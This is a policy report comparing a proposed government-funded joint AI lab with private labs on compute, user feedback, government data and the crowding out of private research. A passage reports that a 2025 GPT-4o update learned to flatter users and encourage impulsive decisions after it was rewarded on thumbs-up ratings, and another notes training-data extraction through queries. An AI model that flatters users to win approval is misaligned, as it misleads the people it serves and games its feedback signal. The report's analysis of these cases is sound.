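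Leicht's lab does well here because it has no customers to serve. If it had to use half its compute for customers, it would have only $150 billion for research, less than the private lab with 50% growth. Even without customers, it would be spending less than half as much as the fastest-growing private lab by the fourth year. Its governments would have to agree on a new budget while that private lab's revenue was still rising. The European lab would fall behind even a private lab that had stopped growing.

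The table favours the projects by leaving out investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale then added about $79 billion. If it spent half of this money on research compute, the total in the second row would rise from $160 billion to more than $270 billion. The table also leaves out the project's wait for its first data centre. Partly for these reasons, Leicht's lab looked weaker in the earlier comparison with OpenAI, which buys far more compute than its sales can pay for.

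On the same assumptions, Anthropic uses about 29 cents of compute to earn each dollar of sales. A project that turned away customers would save those 29 cents and some spending on sales and support, but lose the dollar. Sacra warns that Anthropic's published compute costs cover more than serving customers, so the true figure could be quite different. During a chip shortage, the saved compute could matter more than the lost dollar, because the project might not be able to buy more chips at any reasonable price.

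### How does use improve a model?

Ratings are the simplest kind of feedback. A user marks an answer as good or bad, or chooses between two answers. The lab then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives answers A and B scores a and b, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The lab adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly.

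Programming tools can learn from what users do as well as from their ratings. Cursor, which makes one such tool, described its method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, which the user can accept or ignore. Cursor wanted the model to make a suggestion only when the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it, so it gave the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%.

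Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to ignore fewer bad ones. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor could release a version and collect enough data for the next training step within two hours. A project with a few thousand users could not improve its model this way nearly as fast.

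A model can learn more from failed tasks than from ratings. An AI agent's records may show that it broke a program and the user then undid its changes. If the lab has permission to use the records, engineers can recreate the broken program, write an automatic test for a correct repair, and have the model attempt the task thousands of times.

Before replacing a model, a lab can give the new version to a small random group of users. It can then compare this group with everyone else on how many tasks they finish and how often they return. Because the group is random, any large difference probably comes from the model rather than the users.

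Wide use also reveals misuse that testers didn't think of. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. Staff can turn such cases into tests and filters. A project without outside users would have less misuse to deal with, but would also learn less about how people might misuse its models if they were stolen or later released.

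### Does learning from customers create a lasting advantage?

In a 2020 Harvard Business Review article, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argued that the advantage a company gets from customer data depends on how much the data improves the product, how soon extra data stops helping, how quickly the data goes out of date, and whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere. They also distinguished learning that improves a product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. For example, an AI system that remembers one company's software mainly makes that company less likely to switch.

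Studies of search engines suggest that user data gives a company an advantage, but more in some cases than others. Klein and colleagues (2022) compared Google with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Human judges found the results about equally good for popular searches, but Cliqz did much worse on rare ones, for which it had little data. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search companies kept user data for less time. If the same holds for AI, a project could learn common tasks from a modest number of users but would struggle with unusual ones, and a rival's old records would matter less than its steady supply of new ones.

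DeepSeek came close to the frontier before it had a large public following, so a lab doesn't need hundreds of millions of users to build a strong model. However, DeepSeek may have benefited from other companies' users through distillation.

User data can also improve a model's popularity more than its ability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. With the most data, the model's win rate on a test resembling the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

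OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

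Randomised tests had not caught the problem, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable responses. A project that relied less on public approval might avoid this mistake, though its own staff and paid testers could also reward a model for agreeing with them.

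### Could the project learn without customers?

OpenAI's early work suggests that realistic requests matter more than paying customers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues collected requests from people using OpenAI's models, then paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Nearly 80% of the time, they also preferred a larger version to models of the same size trained on public collections of language tasks, which contained few of the open-ended writing requests that real users made.

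Some substitutes for user data would be cheap. Hiring 10,000 experts for 500 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $500 million a year, or 0.4% of the annual budget of Leicht's lab and about 4% of the European coalition lab's. Doctors, lawyers and engineers can explain why an answer is wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't. But experts invent tasks they think people will need, and may miss the careless or confused requests that real users make.

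Simulated tasks can provide almost unlimited practice when a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, without human ratings. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This method works less well for a legal memo or a conversation with a worried patient, because no simple program can check whether the model succeeded.

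The project's own staff would give it demanding users from the start. But if 3,000 technical staff each made 100 requests, that would be only 300,000 requests a day, less than a thousandth of what Cursor's Tab handled in 2025. The staff would also be mostly programmers and researchers, so the project would learn little about how a nurse or a shopkeeper uses AI.

Government users could fill much of this gap. France and Germany together employ more than 10 million people in public services, including teachers, nurses and tax officials. If a tenth of them made ten requests a day, the project would get more than 10 million requests daily. Confidentiality rules would stop it from training on many of these. Civil servants who have to use the official system also can't show dissatisfaction by switching to Claude, so the project would need to measure whether their work improved rather than count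 users.

Free public access would provide more varied requests, and the project could limit it to what it needed for research. *WildChat* (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect them. If Anthropic spends half its compute on customers, serving them costs about $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. A free service a twentieth of that size would cost around $1 billion a year, which even the European lab could afford. If the project kept its best models secret for safety reasons, it would have to offer an older one and would learn less about how the new ones fail.

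### How have labs without products done?

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of an AI lab trying to operate without customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to build superintelligence before selling anything, and by April 2025 it had raised $3 billion. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the company's research compute was closer to its larger rivals' than people thought, because they used so much of theirs for inference and products. He also said the plan might change, partly because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. The company's fundraising is evidence that investors will fund such a lab for a while, but it had released no model by the time of the interview, so it had not shown that such a lab can reach the frontier.

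DeepMind has a much longer record. Google bought it in 2014 and paid for years of research that brought in little outside revenue. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and the next year its AlphaFold system made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. Reliable funding let it work on problems with no obvious market. But after ChatGPT succeeded, Google merged DeepMind with another of its research teams and assigned the combined lab to build models for Google's products.

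A lab that delays a product can also lose its place in the market. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to speed up an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known name in AI. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in revenue by selling mainly to businesses, so the delay did not prevent commercial success. But Anthropic still needed investors to pay for its growth in the meantime.

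### What if the project sold its models after all?

Governments have owned commercial technology companies before. Several European states backed Airbus while it sold aircraft to airlines, and Leicht borrows its ownership model. The public would take most of the early risk and own the lab if it succeeded. Members who left early could not simply take back their investment, which would help hold the coalition together.

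According to Forethought, Intelsat based members' votes on how much they used its satellites, and gave each country's companies work in proportion to the country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. An AI project could adopt the same contracting rule, so that a country's investment would not entitle its companies to data centre contracts if they were uncompetitive.

Intelsat also had a protected market at first. Its founding agreements did not allow regional rivals, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. When competition arrived, it had to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules required the same prices everywhere, so developing countries got the lower prices too. Support from rich countries faded, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

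Leicht proposes protected demand for the AI project as well. It would begin as the main supplier to coalition governments and to private users with high security needs. The coalition might then use protectionist measures to make other companies adopt the project's models even where American ones were available. Revenue and experience from industrial customers would help the project improve and eventually sell to the rest of the world. Leicht thinks many foreign buyers would trust it more than American or Chinese suppliers.

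Protected demand would not pay for much of the project at first. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. The EU, Canada and Australia make up roughly a fifth of the world economy, so their share of that spending might be about $24 billion. If the project captured half, it would earn $12 billion a year, about a tenth of its yearly budget in Leicht's plan. The market could grow quickly, but the project would have nothing competitive to sell for about its first two years.

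The policy could also be expensive for everyone else. If a car company's engineers work more slowly with the project's model than with Claude, the company loses money that never appears in the project's accounts. Leicht accepts that forcing firms to use a poor model would be a disaster, and expects the project to need subsidies at first. Protection would weaken the feedback too, because the project has less reason to fix what customers dislike if they can't leave.

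### Which purposes could sales compromise?

Sales would fit well with the aim of making member countries independent of American AI, since a model that nobody uses provides little independence, but less well with open science, because managers with sales targets would probably want to publish less. They might also stop work on unfashionable ideas, and the Centre for Future Generations sees such work as one of a public lab's main advantages.

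Selling models would create the most difficult conflict if the project wanted to pause for safety. It could keep serving its current model during a pause, but customers might leave when rivals released better ones. Suppose the project has a $125 billion annual budget and a six-month pause drives away every customer for those six months. If sales provided a tenth of the budget, the project would lose about $6 billion, which its governments could replace. If sales provided 80%, it would lose $50 billion, perhaps while still owing money for chips and data centres.

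Legal duties might reduce this pressure, but probably would not remove it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board. Even so, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A joint project could reduce its dependence on customers by limiting how much of its budget came from sales, or by having its members promise in advance to replace income lost during a pause.

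## Would data held by governments make its models better?

Government data could make a joint project's models much better in a few fields, such as medicine and materials science, but would probably add little to their general ability. It would put the project ahead of private labs only if the labs couldn't use the same data. They can already use much of it, and in the United States they are helping the government use some of the rest.

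### What do frontier models still need?

General capability means doing well at many kinds of work, such as writing, reasoning and programming. Labs build it mainly from a huge variety of text, and public text isn't running out yet. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Much of it is poor, and FineWeb, a widely used training collection, kept only about 15% of the tokens gathered for it. The same share of the web would still be 75 trillion words, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI expected labs to run short of power and chips before data, though it was least sure about data.

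In their Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues accept that most of the data for frontier AI is already public, and that the most expensive kind comes from expert labelling, which private companies usually pay for and own. Examples made by experts are scarcer than public data, and governments don't have large stores of them. For example, a hospital record contains the diagnosis and the treatment, but rarely the reasoning that a doctor would write out to teach a model.

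Epoch AI estimated that replacing natural data with good synthetic data might double the compute needed for training, so a lab with enough chips can make up for some missing data. Labs also need tasks whose answers a computer can check, like the mathematics problems DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Government records could supply answers that no program can work out. A health archive shows which patients developed cancer five years later, and a weather archive shows where it rained.

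### What do governments hold?

The amounts in the table are examples rather than totals.

| Holding | How much exists | Ready for training? | Can private labs get it? | What it might improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | About 57 million people in England alone | Partly, because hospitals record things differently | Some, through approved research | Predicting disease, finding drugs |
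| Scientific measurements and simulations | Over 150 petabytes at NASA | Varies, and much is raw | Much is open, but not weapons data | Biology, materials, weather |
| Satellite images | Tens of petabytes from European and American civilian satellites | Mostly | Yes, free of charge, except for spy satellites | Mapping crops, floods and buildings |
| Administrative and tax records | Nearly every resident and company | Poorly, because agencies keep separate databases | Rarely | Economic forecasts, public services |
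| Archives and libraries | 13.5 billion pages at the US National Archives | Mostly not yet digitised | Public records yes, but copyright protects many books | Law, history, less common languages |
| Classified material | Secret | Only on secure systems | A few companies, under military contracts | Intelligence analysis, weapons design |

NASA's figure of 150 petabytes comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). If the whole collection consisted of one-megabyte images, it would come to only 3.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of what Meta used, based on Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens per image. At four bytes per token, it would be about 2,500 times the size of Meta's training set, but images need far fewer tokens than that. Training on pictures of Mars also wouldn't teach a model to repair software.

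The National Archives could add more to a language model. At 500 tokens a page, its paper records would come to almost 7 trillion tokens, about a fifth of Alibaba's training set. But many of those pages are forms or handwriting, and scanning them all would take many years. Every lab could train on them once the government published them.

A private collection of documents may not keep a specialised model ahead for long. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained a model partly on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives. Later that year, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, did better than Bloomberg's on several financial tests. GPT-4 could learn about finance from the web. An advantage from health records would probably last longer, because no lab can get millions of patients' histories that way.

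### How did AlphaFold use public data?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 depended on data that scientists had spent half a century collecting. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, researchers have put their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive funded mostly by public money.

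DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures. The model received a protein's sequence, along with related sequences from other public databases, and learned to predict the position of each atom. DeepMind then added the model's own predictions for about 350,000 other sequences to the training data. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict shapes that scientists had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental measurements.

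Repeating the work would cost about $100,000 per structure, by a common estimate. At that price, governments and other funders had provided $17 billion worth of training data. University groups could use the same archive, but DeepMind had more computing power and a larger team of engineers. Within a year, a University of Washington group had published a model that performed nearly as well, drawing on some of DeepMind's ideas.

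If one public lab had kept the archive to itself, DeepMind could not have built AlphaFold 2 this way. But the archive would probably have been much smaller, because researchers around the world contributed to an archive they could all use, and journals required them to deposit their results.

Drug companies have kept many of their protein structures secret. In 2025 several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, began training a shared model on unpublished structures without showing them to one another. If it beats models trained on the public archive, the unpublished data will be a likely reason.

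### Who can use government data now?

#### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to train scientific models on federal data. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes those datasets as the largest such collection in the world. More than 15 agencies have since joined. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, will analyze patients' records and genomes on the Energy Department's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. Most of the planned models are for particular sciences rather than general use.

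Private labs are partners in this work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Anthropic, its model Claude can access fifty years of the department's research. That access would let Claude help the department's scientists, but it would not necessarily let Anthropic train its next model on the data. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support.

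A joint project might have less access to government data than OpenAI. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), template contracts for one round of Genesis funding, exclude foreign entities unless the department grants a waiver. Foreign entities include foreign governments and international organisations. The work must also take place in the United States. A European coalition lab would almost certainly need a waiver. A project led by the United States might need one too, though the US government would have good reason to grant it.

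#### Britain's National Data Library

Britain has chosen broad access for its National Data Library, which it launched in June 2026 with over £100 million. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) lists businesses, academics and public bodies as the intended users. The Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library* explains that the library is the new name for data.gov.uk, which has helped people find open government data since 2010. Anthropic could get anything from that directory that a joint project could.

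More sensitive British data will come through other services. Computer Weekly reports that a single secure access point for health data should be fully operational by December 2030. Museums and libraries are also testing a marketplace where AI developers can license digitised collections, according to techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data*. A rich private lab could afford those licences.

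#### European data spaces

The European Union is building data spaces, common rules and systems for sharing data within a field such as farming, energy or health. Under the EU's regulation on health data, researchers and companies will be able to apply from March 2029 to use patients' records, including to train AI. Public and private labs can both apply. They will work inside secure systems, and patients can opt out.

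European law would make it hard to reserve government data for a joint project. The Data Governance Act of 2022 generally forbids public bodies from granting exclusive rights to reuse protected data. It allows such rights for up to a year when a service in the general interest would otherwise be impossible. A project that takes several years to train a competitive model would probably need a change in the law.

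#### Classified data

The Pentagon has considered letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Under the plan described in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Before this plan, according to The Decoder, models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The labs would gain a customer and some experience, but they couldn't put what those models learned into ChatGPT or Grok.

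Many private models already work on classified systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models because of a dispute with the company over military use. A senior official said that relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A government can therefore take access away from a private lab, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other private labs.

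### What stops governments from using more of it?

Much government data isn't in a usable form. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested more than 100,000 public datasets and found serious problems with quality and access. Some collections are much better. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) found that the National Archives' legal data was almost ready for AI. In the United States, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says much of the national laboratories' archived data is raw or unstructured. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that preparing such datasets still needs "a huge amount of effort". Congress has been reluctant to fund everything he wants.

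Privacy law often restricts the use of data to the purpose for which an agency collected it. European law makes some allowance for scientific research, but a project that sold its models might find it harder to qualify. American tax returns are confidential, with specific exceptions. The Genesis order doesn't remove these limits because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, an executive order can't create new legal authority.

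Even lawful projects can lose public support. In 2025 researchers trained a model called Foresight to predict future illness, using the records of about 57 million people in England with names removed. NHS England paused the work after doctors' representatives questioned whether it went beyond the Covid research for which family doctors had shared the records. Private companies face more suspicion. In 2017 Britain's privacy regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test an app.

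A trained model may also reveal private data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and made it reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data. Developers can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The noise also makes the model less capable. Google's VaultGemma, a small model trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. In a classified system, a model could also reveal secrets to staff cleared to see only some of the material.

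Three American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried training a model together without sharing their data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how each laboratory trains a copy on its own computers, then sends only the copy's weights to the others. Software averages the three sets and returns the result for another round of training. Members of a joint project could use this method to train on health records or secrets without sending them abroad. But the weights can still contain memorised data, and the laboratories have built only a prototype.

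### Would pooling the data give the project an advantage?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that pooled data would give a partnership of middle powers "a scale and differentiation advantage". Members would share the cost of cleaning and labelling data, then add their own datasets and some from willing companies.

The claim about scale is weak because private labs can train on the same web, which holds far more text than the members' archives. Members would save money by sharing the cost of expert labelling, but the leading labs can already afford such labelling.

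Government data could plausibly make the project's models better than private labs' models in some areas. Some middle powers have records that cover their whole population for decades, while American health records are split among many hospitals and insurers. In 2023 Danish researchers trained a model on national records of people's jobs, income and health, and it predicted early deaths better than earlier methods. National libraries can also help with languages that have little text online. A Norwegian project found that adding copyrighted books and newspapers to the training data improved models' Norwegian.

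These advantages wouldn't require a frontier lab. A government could train an open-weight model further on health records, at a small fraction of the cost of building a new one. Hospitals might prefer the result to ChatGPT, but OpenAI would keep its other customers and could go on training larger models.

A coalition could most easily keep control of data it hasn't collected yet, because no one else would depend on it. The Genesis Mission, for instance, plans robotic laboratories that run their own experiments. But private companies can build such laboratories too. Periodic Labs, one of the Energy Department's 24 partners, raised $300 million in 2025 to produce experimental data for its own models.

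## Would public spending drive out private research or attract more of it?

Public research funding has increased private research more often than it has reduced it, which is evidence against the idea that a joint project would make private labs stop. But most of the evidence comes from governments that paid companies to do research or gave them results they could use. Economists know much less about what happens when a government competes with companies to build the same product.

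Public spending crowds out private research when it leads firms to spend less on the same kind of research, and crowds it in when it leads them to spend more. A joint project could do both at once, for example by hiring researchers away from OpenAI while publishing methods that OpenAI then uses.

### How does public research affect private research?

A public project crowds out private research most directly by competing for scarce people and equipment. Firms may also let the government pay for work they would otherwise have paid for themselves. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe how a firm that gets no public money may decide its own research is no longer worth the cost if it expects a government contractor to reach the market first, or expects the government to share the results with its competitors. People who want a public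 project to displace the frontier labs are counting on a similar effect.

Public research can also make private research more profitable. Firms can build on what public scientists discover, though they often need their own researchers to understand it. A government contract may pay for a laboratory that a firm also uses for its own projects, and public programmes train people whom firms later hire. Government funding for a technology can also signal that the government will buy it or encourage others to. *Heart of Darkness* (David and Hall, 2000) gives the example of solar power, where American public research encouraged private research in the 1970s.

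### Can private spending rise while private research falls?

Most studies measure research in money, which can be misleading when researchers are scarce. David and Hall show why with a simple model in which the total number of researchers, L, is fixed. Private firms employ P of them, the government employs the rest, and everyone earns the same wage, w. The government's budget is therefore

G = w × (L − P),

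and private firms spend w × P. When G rises, w always rises and P always falls. Private spending still rises if each 1% fall in P pushes the wage up by more than 1%.

Suppose private labs employ 10,000 researchers at $1 million each, and a public project hires 2,000 of them, leaving the labs with 8,000. If the competition raises pay by 10%, the labs' wage bill falls from $10 billion to $8.8 billion. If it raises pay by 50%, the bill grows to $12 billion, and an economist who looked only at spending would call this crowding in, even though the labs have lost a fifth of their researchers.

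David and Hall expect private spending to rise more often where private firms employ most of the researchers, as they do in frontier AI. Private spending on chips could rise in the same way. If a project took a tenth of a year's AI chips and output stayed the same, private buyers would get 10% fewer chips, but they would spend more in total if prices rose by more than about 11%.

### What have economists found?

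David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of research and found that about thirty studies leaned towards public spending attracting private research. They did not consider the question settled, because the studies covered such different programmes, periods and countries. They also note that governments choose whom to fund, which can bias all of this research. If governments favour firms that are already expanding, private research will seem to respond to public money even when it doesn't.

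Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defence budgets to get around this problem. Wars and changes of government alter defence spending for reasons that have little to do with firms' research plans, and these shifts in spending affect aerospace far more than textiles. They compared 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009. A 10% increase in public research funding raised private research spending by 5–6%. In a separate analysis of French firms, each extra euro of public money led the firm that received it to spend about €0.85 more of its own, although that estimate is imprecise.

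Grants to small businesses have a more mixed record. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten studied 513 firms involved in the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which makes large American agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. Some agencies had much more to give than others, so firms in well-funded fields were more likely to win awards, whatever their own plans. Wallsten used these differences to estimate that a typical $500,000 award led a firm to cut its own research spending by about $530,000. He suspects that officials choose commercially promising projects, which firms would have funded anyway, because products that sell make the programme look successful.

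The estimate covers only 81 companies, because only publicly traded companies had to disclose their research spending. Its margin of error is also wide, from a cut of about $80,000 to one of $980,000.

ITIF (2020), a think tank that supports federal research funding, cites a more encouraging finding by the economist Sabrina Howell that winning an SBIR award doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. ITIF suggests that awards reassure investors about a firm's quality, but Howell attributed the effect to firms using the money to build prototypes. She found the doubling for small, early awards and little benefit from the larger, later kind that Wallsten studied, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both results are also weak evidence about frontier labs, since Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) found that SBIR firms pursue very different strategies from firms with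 venture capital.

#### Scientists' wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, finds that much of any increase in research spending goes into higher pay, because salaries make up most of that spending and a country can't train physicists quickly. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports the figures for the American defence build-up of 1980–84. Federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP, which Goolsbee estimates raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

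Firms without federal contracts had to pay more too, so the same budget bought them less research. Goolsbee concluded that earlier estimates of how well public research funding worked might be 30–50% too high.

Moretti and colleagues found that French firms' research staff grew about as fast as their research spending, which suggests that researchers were easier to hire. They may have found this partly because they studied particular firms and industries. An aerospace company can recruit engineers from carmakers, but the carmakers may then do less research. Immigration can also add researchers. Romer notes that between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates American universities awarded to foreigners each year rose from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to citizens rose by only about a fifth or a quarter.

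#### Health research and the space race

Medical research provides some of the best evidence that public spending attracts private research. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientific panels rank the applications, but separate institutes for particular diseases fund them, so research of similar quality can win or lose depending on an institute's budget. The economists used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to between two and three more patents by private drug and biotechnology companies. They counted patents rather than private spending, so higher wages alone could not explain the result.

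The space race had narrower effects. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a Moon programme would need. They then used American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills, so that NASA's choice of contractors would not distort the comparison. In the American Economic Association's interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says the companies that benefited grew by 35–50%, but the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties.

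Whalley says that each dollar of NASA spending raised output by only about 30 cents. He and Kantor measured manufacturing rather than private research, so this doesn't prove that NASA crowded out other firms' research. But they also found that inventors moved towards the places where NASA's contractors were growing, as one would expect if the programme was competing for a limited number of skilled people. Kantor says the wider benefit was small because NASA mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge.

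Much of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from differences between the programmes. NIH published discoveries that any drug company could use, while NASA paid for one enormous engineering job. The firms Wallsten studied received money for projects close to the market, which they had their own reasons to pursue.

### Which results would apply to a joint AI project?

None of these programmes tried to replace the firms it affected. NIH doesn't sell drugs in competition with Pfizer, and private contractors made up 90% of NASA's total workforce in 1965. But a coalition lab would do the research itself and train models that people could use instead of ChatGPT.

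The closest match to a public joint project would be research that governments do in their own laboratories. Bruce and de Figueiredo note that economists have studied this relatively little, even though the US government spent over $36 billion on it in the 2018 fiscal year, more than any single American company spent on research. David, Hall and Toole largely leave it out of their review. Moretti and colleagues included research at universities and government laboratories as a check on their main result and found no significant effect on business research. They did not design the check to answer this question, so it is only weak evidence that a public lab might leave the amount of private research roughly unchanged.

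In its first years, a joint project would probably crowd out some private research because it would need inputs that nobody can produce quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls the AI chip supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds little when prices rise. Experienced frontier researchers are also scarce. Immigration would help less than it did in Romer's example because the labs already recruit worldwide, and a researcher who moves from London to Paris doesn't add to the worldwide supply.

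The effect on pay could be much larger than in the 1980s. Leicht's staff budget for a middle-power lab averages about $16 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized payroll in the third quarter of 2026. But the labs could absorb some of the cost by paying more in shares, and AI agents may take over part of the work.

Later the balance would probably shift towards crowding in. If the project's orders persuaded TSMC to build another factory, private labs could buy some of its chips. People who learned to manage large training runs at the project could take that experience to Anthropic. David and Hall describe how big programmes such as Apollo sharply raised scientists' pay, which fell again when spending dropped, leaving more trained people for private firms to hire. If governments cancelled a joint project after five years, its former rivals could hire its staff and rent its data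 centres.

### Would the project strengthen the labs it hoped to replace?

A public project that practised open science would probably attract more private research. Google and OpenAI could use its published methods, as drug companies use NIH research, and run them on far more chips than the project had. More private research would be a success for EFAI, which wants to create start-ups and publish its work, but a failure for a project meant to make private labs give up.

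Paying the labs to do the work would also strengthen them, so the project could finance its competitors. If the French estimate applied, giving them $12 billion a year, about the annual budget of the European coalition lab, would lead them to spend roughly $10 billion more of their own. Forethought's plan would make the labs contractors, but it would reduce this risk by banning frontier training outside the project.

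A secretive project might instead reduce private research. Moretti and colleagues also found that public funding abroad generally raised private research in the same industry at home, whereas private research abroad had no effect or lowered it, particularly between countries with similar technologies. They suggest the difference may arise because publicly funded researchers have to publish more or do more basic work. A joint lab that kept its methods secret and competed for customers would resemble a foreign company more than a foreign research programme. These findings are some of the best statistical evidence for displacement, but the reductions were partial, and they came from ordinary industries in which no single competitor was trying to end everyone else's research.

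Secrecy would therefore suit a project that wanted to displace the labs, and it would fit Forethought's wish to protect dangerous models from theft. But it would lose much of the public benefit that usually justifies government research, and departing staff would still take some knowledge with them.

### Would another competitor speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI safety object to a public lab because it would be one more developer trying to get ahead. Private labs might respond by raising more money and spending less time on testing. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team can work faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can increase the danger. Other governments, most obviously China's, might also respond. Moretti and colleagues mention that a country may raise its research funding because a competitor has done so.

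Supporters can reply that a credible public leader would deter investors from funding a race at all. This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. In a 1987 model of a research race, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. A public project could therefore discourage private research if it were far ahead, but stimulate it if it were close behind the leader.

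Leicht's lab would probably open behind the leader and have to catch up before it could pull ahead, and its rivals would feel more pressure as it got closer. The European coalition lab would probably be too far behind to worry other labs. Neither would open with the lead that the reply depends on. But the objection is weaker than it may sound, because the labs are already racing one another and one more competitor might not change their behaviour much. Brundage's coalition avoids most of the problem because it would bring existing companies together and so reduce the number of competitors.

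David and Hall suggest that crowding out some private research could be an improvement, because firms racing for a prize that mostly goes to the winner may spend more on research than is good for society. But they found little evidence that this was common, and they thought governments should first consider changing the rewards that caused the race. They also doubted that officials could target public research precisely enough to displace only the wasteful part.

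### What would settle the question?

The clearest evidence would be what private labs did after governments committed serious money. The labs' spending alone would not be enough, for the reason David and Hall give, so we would also need to count chips and track pay. The table shows what each effect would do, compared with what would have happened without the project.

| Main effect of the project | Private research spending | Chips private labs use for research | Researchers' pay |
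|---|---|---|---|
| Takes scarce staff and chips | Could rise or fall | Fewer | Higher |
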